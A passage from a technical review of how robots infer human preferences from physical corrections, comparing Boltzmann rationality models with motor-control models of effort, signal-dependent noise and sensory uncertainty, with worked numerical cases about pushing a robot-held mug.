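The restricted rule needs no information about the person's arm. It removes a side effect that is smaller than the change the person intended, whether the cause is a trembling hand, the weight of the arm or the geometry of the robot. This is a considerable advantage because the robot can rarely identify the cause.

A constant unintended pull can still affect the weights, because deliberate corrections shrink as the robot improves while the pull stays the same. Suppose a person lowers the mug over three timesteps while unintentionally pulling it towards them by the same amount each time. With a learning rate of 1, the robot applies the made-up changes below directly to the weights.

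| | Closeness to table | Closeness to person |
|---|---|---|
| First timestep | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Second timestep | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Third timestep | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Learned with the standard rule | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Learned with the restricted rule | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The restricted rule removes two thirds of the unintended learning. But at the third timestep the pull is larger than the correction, so the rule updates the wrong feature and discards what the person was trying to teach. The robot ends with a better weight on one feature and a worse one on the other, as it did in the user study when only the height was wrong. If the person keeps a hand on the arm after the mug reaches the right height, both rules keep adding 0.08 at every timestep.

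Eventually the mug comes uncomfortably close and the person pushes it away, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose they push with half a newton for every centimetre that the mug is too close, while their arm still pulls it towards them with 1 newton. The forces cancel when the mug is 2 centimetres too close. The robot then registers no force in that direction and stops learning, although the person still wants the mug farther away.

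Restricting the update also can't help when the unintended force changes the same feature as the intended one. If someone lowers the mug and partly rests their arm on it, the push and the resting arm both bring the mug closer to the table. Both rules then give closeness to the table the same excessive weight. Correcting this would require knowing how much of the downward force came from the resting arm.

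### How people interpret a partner's push

People face a similar problem when they carry a table together. Each person feels one combined force, which includes their partner's mistakes and the weight and stiffness of their partner's arm, but they still seem to get useful information from it.

*Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements* (Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people use touch and their sense of their own movement to estimate what their partner is aiming for. In the experiments, pairs followed the same moving target while a robotic device linked their hands. Both partners did better when linked, even if one was worse at the task. In the model, each person uses the force to infer where their partner thinks the target is, and combines this with what they can see. The model explained people's behaviour better than earlier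 models did, and a robot partner that used it helped people about as much as a human partner.

Takagi, Hirashima and colleagues (2019), in *Individuals physically interacting in a group rapidly coordinate their movement*, cite an earlier finding that a stronger physical connection gives people a better estimate of their partner's target. They extended the experiment to groups of three and four, and the better performers could still follow the target accurately while linked to worse ones. In *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics*, the better partner in a stiffly linked pair stayed as accurate as when alone but had to work harder. By analogy, a stiffer robot might let a person sense its plan more clearly but make corrections more tiring.

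*Small forces that differ with prior motor experience can communicate movement goals* (Sawers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2017) argues that even very small forces can carry information between people who move together. This is a reason not to ignore every force below a few newtons, which is about the size of the unwanted forces that Edraki and colleagues measured. Because informative and unwanted forces may be the same size, the robot would have to tell them apart by their pattern.

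These results are encouraging for reward inference, but the tracking tasks are much simpler than correcting how a robot carries a mug. Both partners in a tracking task want to reach the same target, so each only has to infer a position, whereas a robot interpreting a correction has to infer several feature weights at once.

The stiffness of the arm may carry information as well. Cheng, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Interacting humans and robots can improve sensory prediction by adapting their viscoelasticity*, analysed 22 linked pairs in which each person saw the target either clearly or as a blurry cloud of dots. People tensed their muscles less when their own view was blurry, as in the earlier wrist experiment, and slightly more when their partner's view was blurry. A model that minimises tracking error and effort, given noisy senses, reproduced this pattern. The researchers had fitted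 three of its parameters to the same data, which covered only four conditions, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new results would be.

The model also set the stiffness of a robot linked to 12 people. When the robot's estimate of the target's position was wrong and the person could see the target clearly, the model reduced the robot's stiffness to about a fifth of its usual value. People then needed less effort than with a robot that stayed stiff. If people stiffen their arms when they are confident, a robot could take a stiff arm as a sign that the person is sure about the correction. But the person could also be bracing against a jerky robot.

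## Motor-control models as models of a correction

The Boltzmann model treats a push as a single choice, in which the person compares the possible pushes and usually picks a good one. But lowering a mug takes half a second or more, and during that time the person watches the mug, feels the robot resist and adjusts their force. Motor-control models describe this process. They predict the push by assuming that the person does as well as they can with a noisy arm and imperfect senses. This gives the robot a different P(push | θ) to use in Bayes' rule.

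The standard version is the *linear-quadratic model with signal-dependent noise*, which the neuroscientist Emanuel Todorov published in 2005. "Linear" means that the position, velocity and force at each moment are weighted sums of their values a moment earlier, and "quadratic" means that the penalty for errors and effort grows with their squares.

### A push as a controlled movement

Suppose the person is pushing the mug down. Let p be its distance below the robot's planned path, v its downward velocity and f the person's force. The robot uses impedance control with stiffness k and damping b, and m is the mass that the person has to move. After a short time step Δt,

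$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \Delta t\, v_t \qquad\qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \frac{\Delta t}{m}\left(f_t - kp_t - bv_t\right)$$

The person controls the force f only through a command, u, which their nervous system sends and their muscles turn into force after a lag. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) models the lag as two filters in a row, each with a time constant of 40 milliseconds. With these filters, a sudden change in the command takes roughly 70 milliseconds to produce half of its effect on the force.

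It is convenient to collect all these quantities in one list, the *state* x. It contains the mug's position and velocity, the person's force, the condition of the muscle and the position the person wants. The whole system is then

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + \xi_t + \varepsilon_t C u_t$$

The matrix A describes what would happen without a new command, including the pull of the robot's spring and damper. B describes the effect of the command. The term ξ is random noise of constant size. The last term is the signal-dependent noise, in which ε is a random number with mean zero and variance one. Because ε multiplies the command, doubling the command doubles the typical error. C sets the size of this error and the directions in which it acts.

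In the simulations by Karg and colleagues, the command includes random noise with a standard deviation of half the command at every 10-millisecond step. Muscle lag averages out much of this noise, but the force of a steady push would still vary by about 13%. Jones and colleagues measured only about 2% in splinted thumbs. The larger value may suit fast reaches, but it also illustrates Nagamori and colleagues' criticism that modellers choose the noise to fit the movements they want to explain.

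The person doesn't know the state exactly. Their senses provide

$$y_t = Hx_t + \omega_t + \epsilon_t D x_t$$

H determines which parts of the state the person can sense, ω is sensory noise of constant size, and the last term makes errors grow with the size of what the person senses. A designer can represent delay by keeping earlier values in the state and using H to select an old one. Touch may need its own channel. In their model of linked partners, Cheng and colleagues give the sense of touch a bias, which comes from the partner's tracking errors, and noise that depends on how soft the link is. Someone pushing a springy robot might similarly sense only vaguely where it is heading.

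From these signals the person forms an estimate of the state, x̂, and acts on it:

$$e_t = y_t - H\hat x_t \qquad\qquad \hat x_{t+1} = K_t\, e_t + A\hat x_t + Bu_t \qquad\qquad u_t = -L_t\,\hat x_t$$

Here e is the difference between what the person senses and what they expected to sense. The new estimate combines a prediction with an adjustment based on e. K sets how much the person trusts their senses over their prediction, and L sets how strongly they respond to the estimated error. A person who thinks the mug is already low enough will stop pushing, even if it isn't.

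Both K and L follow from the cost that the person is trying to minimise:

$$J = E\left[x_N^\top Q_N x_N + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left(x_t^\top Q_t x_t + u_t^\top R\, u_t\right)\right]$$

E is the average over all the noise, and N is the last time step. Q encodes preferences about the task. One entry might penalise the squared distance between the mug's height and the height the person wants, and another might penalise the mug's sideways distance from a preferred line. Q_N encodes the same kind of preferences for the end of the movement. The entries of Q and Q_N serve as feature weights. R is the effort cost, which applies to the muscle command rather than the torque at the robot's joints.

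A preference such as "don't pass over the laptop" doesn't fit this form well, because it isn't a squared distance from a preferred point. The designer would have to approximate it or use a nonlinear version of the model.

In the motor-control model, only the ratios between the costs affect behaviour. Doubling every weight, including the one on effort, changes nothing, because the randomness comes from the noise terms. In the Boltzmann model, the same doubling makes the person's behaviour less random.

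The effort weight c in the one-dimensional example also depends on the robot as well as the person. Holding the mug a distance p below the planned path takes a force of kp, and the penalty grows with the square of that force. Doubling the robot's stiffness k therefore quadruples the penalty for the same displacement. With w at 2, c would rise from 1 to 4, and someone who wants the mug 12 centimetres lower would push it down by 4 centimetres instead of 8.

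### Noise changes the average push

Noise that grows with the command affects more than the scatter. Suppose a person aims to push the mug down by a distance a, and the standard deviation of the result is a fraction s of a. Their average cost is

$$w(d-a)^2 + ws^2a^2 + ca^2$$

which is lowest when

$$a = \frac{wd}{w+c+ws^2}$$

The noise acts like extra effort. With w at 2, c at 1 and d at 12, a person with no noise aims for 8 centimetres. If s is 0.3, they aim for about 7.5, because a longer push would also be less accurate. If s is only 0.1, they aim less than a millimetre short of 8 centimetres.

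Karg and colleagues derive the general result that the average movement depends only on the costs when all the noise has constant size, but also on the noise when some of it is signal-dependent. A robot that models the noise incorrectly can therefore misjudge what the person wants even after averaging many pushes, though the example suggests that the error is small unless the noise is large.

### Inferring costs from a partly hidden process

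The robot can record how its arm moves and perhaps the force on it, but not what the person sensed, where they thought the mug was or what command they sent to their muscles. The person's next move depends on where they think the mug is, which depends on everything they have sensed so far. The mug's current position therefore isn't enough to predict its next one.

Schultheis and colleagues, whose model of noisy perception and action came up earlier, solve this by having the observer keep a running guess about the person's estimate. They split the probability of a whole movement into a product of predictions, each of which uses the movement up to that point:

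$$p(x_{1:T}\mid\theta) = p(x_1\mid\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the unknown costs. For each candidate θ, the robot would do the following:

1. Calculate K and L, which determine how a person with these costs would interpret their senses and respond.
2. Predict the next state and the person's next estimate together. The two are easier to predict as a pair, because the pair depends only on its previous values and new noise.
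3. Compare the predicted state with what the arm actually did. The probability of the actual state is one factor in the product.
4. Update the guess about the person's estimate, and repeat from step 2.

For example, if the mug moves down more slowly than predicted, the person may think it is lower than it is, and the robot shifts its guess in that direction. The candidate with the highest product is the best explanation of the movement.

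The calculation is approximate. Signal-dependent noise multiplies the command by a random number, and the command depends on an estimate the robot is unsure about. The product of these two uncertain quantities doesn't follow a normal distribution, so Schultheis and colleagues replace it at each step with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. K and L are approximate too. *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control* (Karg, Hess and colleagues, 2023) notes that how to find exact solutions is still an open question when the person's senses give only partial information. The "optimal" person in these models therefore follows the best strategy researchers know how to compute.

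### Do the recovered costs match the true ones?

Schultheis and colleagues tested their method on a simulated arm with a single joint. The method had to recover three unknown costs, for effort and for the arm's velocity and acceleration at the end of the reach. With 100 simulated reaches per setting, the typical error in the recovered costs was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. A version that ignored signal-dependent noise had an error of 1.766. Giving that version constant noise of the right average size reduced its error to 0.702. If these are natural logarithms, the full method was off by about 3%, compared with a factor of nearly six for the version that ignored signal-dependent noise and a factor of two for the version with constant noise.

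This is good evidence that ignoring signal-dependent noise can badly distort the inferred costs. But the comparison favours the full method, because the simulated arm followed that method's assumptions exactly and the researchers gave it the size of the noise. The method also did well on simulated eye movements and on 2,000 randomly generated control problems.

The only real movements in the paper came from a rhesus monkey reaching from a central point to targets around it. Simulations with the fitted costs looked much like the monkey's reaches. The monkey's true costs are unknown, so the resemblance can't show that the method found them.

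In fact, a model can reproduce a movement almost perfectly with the wrong costs. Karg and colleagues estimated the costs and the noise together. Their method alternates between the two, adjusting each until the predicted average and variance of the movement match the observed ones. They tested it on a simulated hand moving 10 centimetres in each of two directions, and gave it the exact average and variance, as if they had recorded an unlimited number of reaches. The fitted model accounted for at least 99.6% of almost every curve they compared, and 96.5% of the worst one. The parameters were much less accurate:

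| Parameter | Error |
|---|---|
| Signal-dependent motor noise | 3% |
| Effort weight | 41% |
| Weight on force at the end | 64% |
| Weight on velocity at the end | 98% in one direction, 394% in the other |
| Noise in sensing position | Estimates more than 500 times too large |

The errors in the weights are relative to the weight on final position. The sensory noise was hard to estimate because a good internal estimate filters most of it out, so it has little effect on the movement. For a robot that learns from pushes, the error in the effort weight is more worrying. In the one-dimensional example, a robot needs c/w to work out that a push of 8 centimetres means the person wants 12. With a 41% error in c/w, it would infer 13.6 centimetres if its estimate were too high and 10.4 if it were too low.

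Constant noise has a different drawback. It leaves the two directions in this simulation independent, so halving both the sideways preference and the penalty on sideways effort doesn't change the movement. The robot therefore can't infer how much the person cares about sideways position compared with height unless it knows the effort penalties.

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to nonlinear movements, such as those of an arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The extended method approximates the nonlinear equations with linear ones near the recorded movement, then follows much the same steps as the original. It estimates two costs (effort and final velocity) and two noise levels (motor and sensory).

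The new method was compared with one that extends the Boltzmann model to sequences of actions and has no model of the senses. For the two-jointed arm, the median error was 11% with the new method and 93% with the Boltzmann one. The new method was also more accurate in the three other tasks, although its median error rose to 31% for navigation and 41% for balancing a pole on a cart. All the movements were simulated, with 50 for each parameter setting, and the simulated agents had a kind of sensory noise that only the new method could represent.

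Another of their simulations shows how a robot could mistake uncertainty for preference. An agent has to reach a target in the dark and can judge its own position better near a light, so it goes towards the light first and then turns to the target. The new method correctly attributed the detour to poor vision. The Boltzmann method found the right target but inferred that the agent also liked being near the light. Similarly, someone correcting a robot might pull the mug closer to see how full it is, and a robot with no model of their eyesight would infer that they want the mug close to them.

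Straub and colleagues keep the exponential form, however. Their method lets the agent choose commands somewhat randomly, as in the Boltzmann model, and adds sensory and motor noise. A robot could model corrections the same way and estimate from the data how much of the scatter comes from each source. Straub and colleagues warn that the method probably won't work with many parameters, because several combinations of values may explain the same movement.

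### Estimating costs while a person holds a robot

All these results come from free movements, and almost all from simulations. A few studies estimate a person's cost function during physical contact with a robot. In *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory* (2023), people moved a UR5 robot arm to a target while the robot also applied force. The study used inverse optimal control to estimate how each person weighted errors against effort. The robot was given the target in advance, and participants knew how it would behave. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) updates its estimate of the person's irrationality during the task, but it also assumes that the person's goal is fixed and available to the robot.

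That is reasonable for a robot that helps someone reach a shared goal. A robot that learns from a correction instead needs to find out what the person wants, which is easier if it already knows their effort costs and noise.

In *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience*, Kille, Varga and Hohmann (2024) jointly estimated 13 cost and noise parameters for one person holding a real robot arm. The arm simulated the feel of moving a damped object with a mass of 50 kilograms. The person made 75 movements between marked positions, and the researchers analysed the 17 that went from 12 centimetres on one side of the centre to 12 centimetres on the other.

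The fitted model moved more slowly than the person, and its peak variance was about 25% too low. Its signal-dependent noise was also very large, with a standard deviation of 1.25 times the command at each time step. This parameter may include variation from other sources, such as differences in how the person planned each reach. The researchers consider the fit good enough for designing a controller, which only needs the variance to be roughly right. It is less clear whether the fit would be good enough for inferring preferences, because Karg and colleagues' method recovered the costs badly even though its fit was nearly perfect.

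The controller comes from earlier simulations by Kille and colleagues. Their method adds the machine's command to the equation for the state and calculates the average and variance of the combined movement of person and machine. An optimiser chooses the machine's cost function so that the movement ends close to the target and varies little there. The designer decides whether the machine should preserve or reduce the person's natural variability halfway through the movement.

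The researchers simulated a hand moving 10 centimetres in each of two directions and a 10-kilogram tool moving 50 centimetres. The table shows the results for one direction, and the results for the other were the same.

| | Person alone | Preserving variability | Reducing variability | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: average miss at the end | 2.1 mm | 0.4 mm | 0.5 mm | 5.6 mm |
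| Hand: variance halfway (10⁻⁵ m²) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Hand: variance at the end (10⁻⁶ m²) | 12.1 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| Tool: average miss at the end | 15.0 mm | 0.03 mm | 0.05 mm | 11.0 mm |
| Tool: variance halfway (10⁻⁵ m²) | 16.6 | 18.1 | 7.6 | 9.3 |

The improvements in accuracy are large, but the new controller was optimised for exactly these measures, while the researchers set the conventional controller's costs by hand to resemble the person's. The new controller also had perfect information about the simulated person. Even so, the conventional controller had the lowest variance at the end of the hand movement.

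The simulated person, however, doesn't anticipate the machine. They predict the effect of their own command but not the machine's, so they notice its help only through their senses. A real person who has used a robot for a few minutes would probably expect its resistance and push accordingly. The machine also has the same target as the person, so there is nothing to correct. To represent a correction, the model would need a robot with its own plan and a person with beliefs about that plan.

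### When the two models agree

The two models assume different sources of randomness but can make the same predictions, most simply about averages. Straub and colleagues note that with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the Boltzmann model's commands follow a normal distribution centred on the command an optimal controller would give. If motor noise has constant size, the average movement in the motor-control model depends on the same optimal controller. A robot that uses only the average push would then reach the same conclusion with either model, provided both use the same costs.

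The two models sometimes also agree on the scatter. Suppose the person controls the speed of the mug, and constant random noise with a variance of s² per second disturbs its position. They have T seconds and can see the mug perfectly. Moving at speed v takes an effort of rv²/2 per second, and the penalty for missing the desired position at the end is w times the squared error. At a steady speed, moving the mug a distance u takes a total effort of ru²/(2T), so the effort weight c is r/(2T).

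If the person continuously corrects their movement in the best possible way, the final displacement follows a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{wd}{w+c} \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{rs^2}{2(w+c)}$$

These are the same formulas as in the Boltzmann example, with β equal to 1/(rs²). If w = 2, c = 1, d = 12 and T = 1, then r = 2. If s² is 1 square centimetre per second, the mug ends up 8 centimetres lower on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 centimetres. Without feedback, the standard deviation would be 1 centimetre.

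The person in this example never chooses at random. Their arm shakes, and they correct the shaking only as far as the effort is worthwhile. Someone with perfectly steady hands who chose at random among possible displacements, as the Boltzmann model assumes, would produce the same distribution, so an observer could not tell the two people apart from any number of pushes under these conditions. The coefficient β would then measure noise and effort, although its name suggests that it measures rationality.

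The example belongs to a general theory called *path-integral control*, which the physicist Hilbert Kappen introduced in 2005. Todorov published closely related results, including a 2009 paper on efficient ways to compute optimal actions. The main condition is that noise acts through the same channels as the person's commands, with a covariance Σ that is inversely proportional to the effort cost:

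$$\Sigma = \lambda R^{-1}$$

Here λ is a single number for all directions. The paths of an optimally controlled movement then have the probability

$$p(\text{path}) \;\propto\; p_0(\text{path})\; e^{-S(\text{path})/\lambda}$$

where p₀ is the probability that noise alone would produce the path, and S is its cost for the task, not counting effort. Noise alone rarely produces paths that would take a lot of effort, so p₀ supplies the missing effort penalty. The result is a Boltzmann model of whole paths, with β equal to 1/λ.

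This condition is unlikely to hold for a human arm. It requires noise to be largest in the directions that take the least effort. If pushing up takes four times as much effort as an equal push sideways, the upward noise must have half the standard deviation. But a weak muscle has to work harder to produce a given force, and Hamilton and colleagues found that it also produces that force less steadily. Pushes in directions that depend on weak muscles will therefore tend to be noisier and take more effort.

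Signal-dependent noise also breaks the match. If all the noise grows with the command, someone who is happy with the mug's height sends no command and so makes no error. The Boltzmann model predicts that this person will still push the mug up or down at random. The designer could reduce these predicted pushes by raising β, but the model would then predict too little variation in large pushes.

Sensory delay limits how precise a correction can be. In the example above, the Boltzmann variance falls towards zero as the person cares more about the mug's height. But with a sensory delay of 50 milliseconds, the person can't correct for noise in the last 50 milliseconds of the push, and that noise alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.2 centimetres, however much they care. A robot using the Boltzmann model could interpret this scatter as a sign that the exact height matters less to them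 than it does.

A bias is even harder for a Boltzmann model to account for. If the weight of the person's arm pulls the mug down by an extra centimetre and they don't notice, the average push is a centimetre too long. Changing β only changes the spread around that average, so to match the data, a Boltzmann robot has to change its estimate of the person's preferences or effort cost instead. The linear-quadratic model doesn't include this bias automatically either, because its noise averages zero. The designer has to add the weight of the arm to the equations.

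### Parameters, calibration and computing time

The motor-control model has many more parameters than the Boltzmann one. The update rule of Losey and colleagues needs little beyond a learning rate and a number for how far a push bends the path. The 2023 paper by Karg and colleagues uses 24 cost and noise parameters to model a hand as a single point moving in a plane. Applying the model to a robot would also require the mass the person feels when pushing it, how its joints resist and, for a realistic arm, how the person is standing.

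Estimating these numbers takes repeated movements. Kille and colleagues used 17 similar reaches, and the simulation studies often used 50 or 100 per setting, but someone correcting a robot's handling of a mug may push only once or twice. The robot would therefore have to learn the person's effort costs and noise in advance. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review, recommends using inverse optimal control to estimate a person's costs beforehand and having the robot update them from corrections during the task. This should work best if the calibration movements resemble the later task. The estimates could become inaccurate if the person is tired, the posture is different or the robot is stiffer.

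The calculations can also be slow. Karg and colleagues needed about four minutes to fit their simulated hand with constant noise and 19.9 hours with signal-dependent noise. In 2023 they replaced the grid search with a solver that starts from many random points, which made the fitting nearly 33 times faster. Schultheis and colleagues give one second as a plausible time for evaluating their likelihood once in the reaching task. At that speed, testing every combination of ten values for each of three weights would take about 17 minutes, far too long for a robot that has to respond during a push.

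Calculating K and L takes most of that second. In the linear model they depend on the candidate weights but not on the observed movement, so a robot could calculate them in advance for a set of candidates and store them. During the push it would only have to run the prediction and update steps, which are quick. This works only while the robot's stiffness and the person's posture stay close to those used to calculate the stored values.

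Another option is to train a neural network to imitate the optimal person. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, trained one in 10 minutes. Estimating the parameters behind a typical set of 60 actions then took about 10 seconds. This is still slow for use during a push, but it would be fast enough for calibration. The network handles single actions, such as one throw or one burst of force, but not movements that a person adjusts along the way.

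They applied it to human data from three experiments, including one in which people tried to produce forces of 10 to 160 newtons on a robotic device. They compared seven cost functions. For the participant whose results they show, the best one combined the size of the error with a squared effort cost, which supports including effort in a model of how people push. But the choice of cost function greatly changed the estimate of the force this participant expected to have to produce. This ambiguity didn't come from careless pushing, since the participant hit the targets quite accurately.

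## Three worked cases of how the inferred reward changes

A more detailed human model is worth its extra parameters only if it changes what the robot infers. The calculations below show how large that change can be for effort, noise and the robot's confidence in its own interpretation. The costs, forces and noise levels are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic short. In each case the arm behaves like a soft spring that moves 1 centimetre per newton, so a push of 8 newtons moves the mug 8 centimetres.

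### Case 1: effort that depends on direction

Suppose a person wants the mug 10 centimetres lower and 10 centimetres further to one side, and cares equally about both, so w is 1 in each direction. They can lean on the arm to push it down, which gives an effort cost c of 0.25. Pushing sideways is harder from where they sit, so there c is 1. Their hand is perfectly steady. The one-dimensional formula from the Boltzmann example, wd/(w + c), gives the two parts of the push:

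$$u_{\text{down}} = \frac{1\times 10}{1+0.25} = 8 \qquad\qquad u_{\text{side}} = \frac{1\times 10}{1+1} = 5$$

To work backwards, a robot multiplies each part by 1 + c/w, using whatever costs it assumes.

| Effort costs the robot assumes | Inferred distance down | Inferred distance sideways | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 in both directions | 8 × 1.5 = 12 | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 | 1.6 to 1 |
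| 0.25 down, 1 sideways (correct) | 8 × 1.25 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 down, 0.25 sideways | 8 × 2 = 16 | 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 | 2.6 to 1 |

Assuming an equal cost multiplies both distances by the same factor, so they get longer but their ratio stays at 1.6 to 1. Raising the learning rate does the same. A robot that mixes up the two costs does worse than one that ignores effort.

The error grows if the robot already knows where the mug should go and has to infer how much the person cares about each direction. Rearranging the earlier balance between benefit and effort, w(d − u) = cu, gives

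$$w = \frac{cu}{d-u}$$

With an equal cost of 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 8/2 = 2 for height and 0.5 × 5/5 = 0.5 for sideways position. The robot infers that the person cares four times as much about height as about sideways position. With the correct costs, both values are 1.

The push alone does not reveal the costs, because someone with equal costs of 0.5 who wanted the mug 12 centimetres lower and 7.5 centimetres to the side would push in exactly the same way. Researchers who study motor learning face a similar problem. *Learning vs. minding* examines whether people who make larger errors in a new task have learned less, or have learned just as much and are trading accuracy against effort and other costs. *Computational neurorehabilitation* describes a standard model in which people adapt to unfamiliar forces by minimising a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort, the same form of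 cost as in this example.

A robot could assume less about the push and, like Wang and Fitzgerald's method, conclude only that the new movement is better than the old one. Here that would be true for any positive weights on the two directions, so the robot could not rule out equal weights. But if it had to pick the single most likely pair of linear weights of a fixed overall size, it would still pick 1.6 to 1, because those weights make the improvement largest. This result doesn't carry over directly to Wang and Fitzgerald's own value functions, which are nonlinear.

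The difference disappears if pushing takes equal effort in both directions. It also shrinks when the person cares a lot about the result. When they want the mug to move equally far in both directions, the ratio of the pushes is

$$\frac{u_{\text{down}}}{u_{\text{side}}} = \frac{w+c_{\text{side}}}{w+c_{\text{down}}}$$

If w is 10 instead of 1, the person pushes 9.8 centimetres down and 9.1 sideways, and a robot that ignores effort is off by only 7%.

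In some tasks, people hardly fall short of the target. O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, asked 15 people to press two force sensors, with one finger of each hand, so that the total matched a target of 4 to 16 newtons. Participants saw the total on a screen and earned points for accuracy. The fitted model predicted that effort would make them fall short by 0.065%, and on average they had no measurable shortfall. With a shortfall that small, even a fourfold difference in effort penalty between directions would change the ratio by only about 0.2%.

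Effort still strongly influenced how these people divided the force between their fingers. The cost function that best explained the division was about 87% effort and 13% variability, even though the points depended only on accuracy. So effort may determine which of several equally good pushes a person makes without changing the result. Someone correcting a robot at home has no cursor and earns no points, so they probably stop short more than these participants did.

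Posture also affects how evenly the arm can exert force. In the simulations in *Comparison of strength profile representations using musculoskeletal models*, the arm's capacity was fairly even across directions when the hand was in front of the torso, and much less even in other places. Capacity isn't the same as felt effort, but a designer who can keep the robot in front of the person probably has less need for directional costs.

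Repeated pushes also reduce the difference if the robot adopts each new position as its plan, because each push covers 80% of the remaining distance down and half of the remaining distance sideways. After three pushes the mug has moved 9.9 centimetres down and 8.8 sideways, so the ratio has fallen to about 1.1 to 1.

### Case 2: noise that grows with force

This case leaves out effort and assumes that the person's hand is unsteady. The person wants the mug carried at the same height on two trips. On the first trip, the robot carries it 20 centimetres above the table, and the person pushes it down to 12 centimetres with 8 newtons. On the next, the robot carries it at 12 centimetres, and the person pushes it down to 10 centimetres with 2 newtons.

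A robot that assumes equal noise in the two pushes takes the plain average:

$$\hat h = \frac{12+10}{2} = 11.0$$

If the standard deviation is 10% of the force, it is 0.8 centimetres for the hard push and 0.2 for the gentle one. The robot should then weight each height by one over its variance, which is 1/0.64 = 1.5625 for the hard push and 1/0.04 = 25 for the gentle one:

$$\hat h = \frac{1.5625\times 12 + 25\times 10}{1.5625+25} \approx 10.1$$

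The gentle push counts 16 times as much because it is a quarter as strong. The 10% noise level cancels out, so 1% or 20% would give the same answer and change only how sure the robot should be of it.

This weighted average is a shortcut, because it calculates the noise from the force the robot measured. In the motor-control model, noise depends on the force the person meant to produce, and that depends on the height the robot is trying to infer. Write aᵢ for the intended push, which is 20 − h on one trip and 12 − h on the other, and uᵢ for the measured push. With σᵢ = 0.1aᵢ, the full log-likelihood is

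$$\log P = -\sum_i\left[\ln\sigma_i + \frac{(u_i-a_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right] + \text{constant}$$

The shortcut omits the term ln σᵢ. A lower target height means the person intended harder pushes, which are noisier and spread the probability more thinly, so this term favours slightly higher targets. The full calculation gives 10.08 centimetres, compared with 10.12 for the weighted average. With 30% noise it gives 10.2, so the shortcut gets worse as noise increases.

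A robot can get the same answer from a Boltzmann model if each push has its own β. Without an effort term, the Boltzmann variance is 1/(2βw), so with w at 1 the hard push needs a β of about 0.8 and the gentle one a β of 12.5. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly lets β vary with context in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between answers. In effect, this gives less weight to choices that are likely to be unreliable.

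Most methods use one β for everything. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimates it in a calibration phase, in which people give feedback about a reward the robot already knows. For the mug, the robot could ask the person to push it to a marked height several times. But if those pushes were gentle, the estimated β would be 16 times too high for hard ones. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested wrong values of β in gridworlds, which are simple simulated mazes, and found that slightly underestimating a person's rationality seemed better than overestimating it. If the same is true of pushes, a robot limited to one β should calibrate it on hard pushes.

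The weighting makes no difference when the pushes are equally strong or point to the same height. It matters much less when most of the error doesn't depend on force, for example because the person misjudges the height of the mug. If this adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre to both pushes, the best estimate is 10.8 centimetres with 10% motor noise and 11.0, the plain average, with 2%.

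The 2% figure is closer to measurements of steady force, including the averages of 1.3% to 2.4% for different fingers in *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces*. *Visuomotor Correction is a Robust Contributor to Force Variability* reports 4.9% for very low forces and 2.8% for moderate ones. Using those values for the gentle and hard pushes, with motor noise alone, would give an estimate of 10.3 centimetres.

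Noise of 2% is also too low to explain the first push in this example. Someone who wants the mug at 10 centimetres should push it down by 10 on the first trip, with a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres, so a push of only 8 would be ten standard deviations too short. Effort could explain it, because a person with an effort cost of 0.25, as in Case 1, would push by exactly 8 on the first trip and by 1.6 on the second. A robot that attributes the shortfall to noise would infer almost the right height here, but for the wrong reason. If both pushes had been equally hard and had stopped equally short, weighting them by their noise would not have helped.

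Bias causes a similar problem. In *Effect of Force Level and Gender on Pinch Force Perception*, people closed their eyes and tried to reproduce a pinching force they had felt before. They pinched too hard when the force was up to 15% of their maximum and too weakly when it was above about 35% to 40%. If pushes on a robot had the same bias, the weakest would lower the mug too far and the strongest not far enough, so relying on the gentle pushes would replace one error with another.

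### Estimating β from a single push

The first two cases assume that the robot has correctly identified which features the person is correcting, but it may not have. Suppose it has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from the person. If the person pushes the arm away from their body and the arm drops a little as it moves, the robot incorrectly infers that the mug should be lower.

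Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed that the robot should check whether the push was a sensible way to get the change it noticed. If the person could have lowered the mug much more easily, they were probably trying to do something else. The check uses β, which the robot now estimates from the push:

1. The robot bends its path as usual and calculates the features of the bent path.
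2. It assumes that the person chose this change in the features first, and then chose a push that would achieve it. All the pushes that achieve it are equally good for the task, so only effort separates them, and the probability of a push u is proportional to exp(−βλ‖u‖²).
3. It finds u\*, the smallest push that changes the features in the same way.
4. It approximates the normaliser around u\*. With k for the number of dimensions of the push, the log-probability is then

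$$\log P(u\mid\beta) \approx -\beta\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right) + \frac{k}{2}\log\beta + \text{constant}$$

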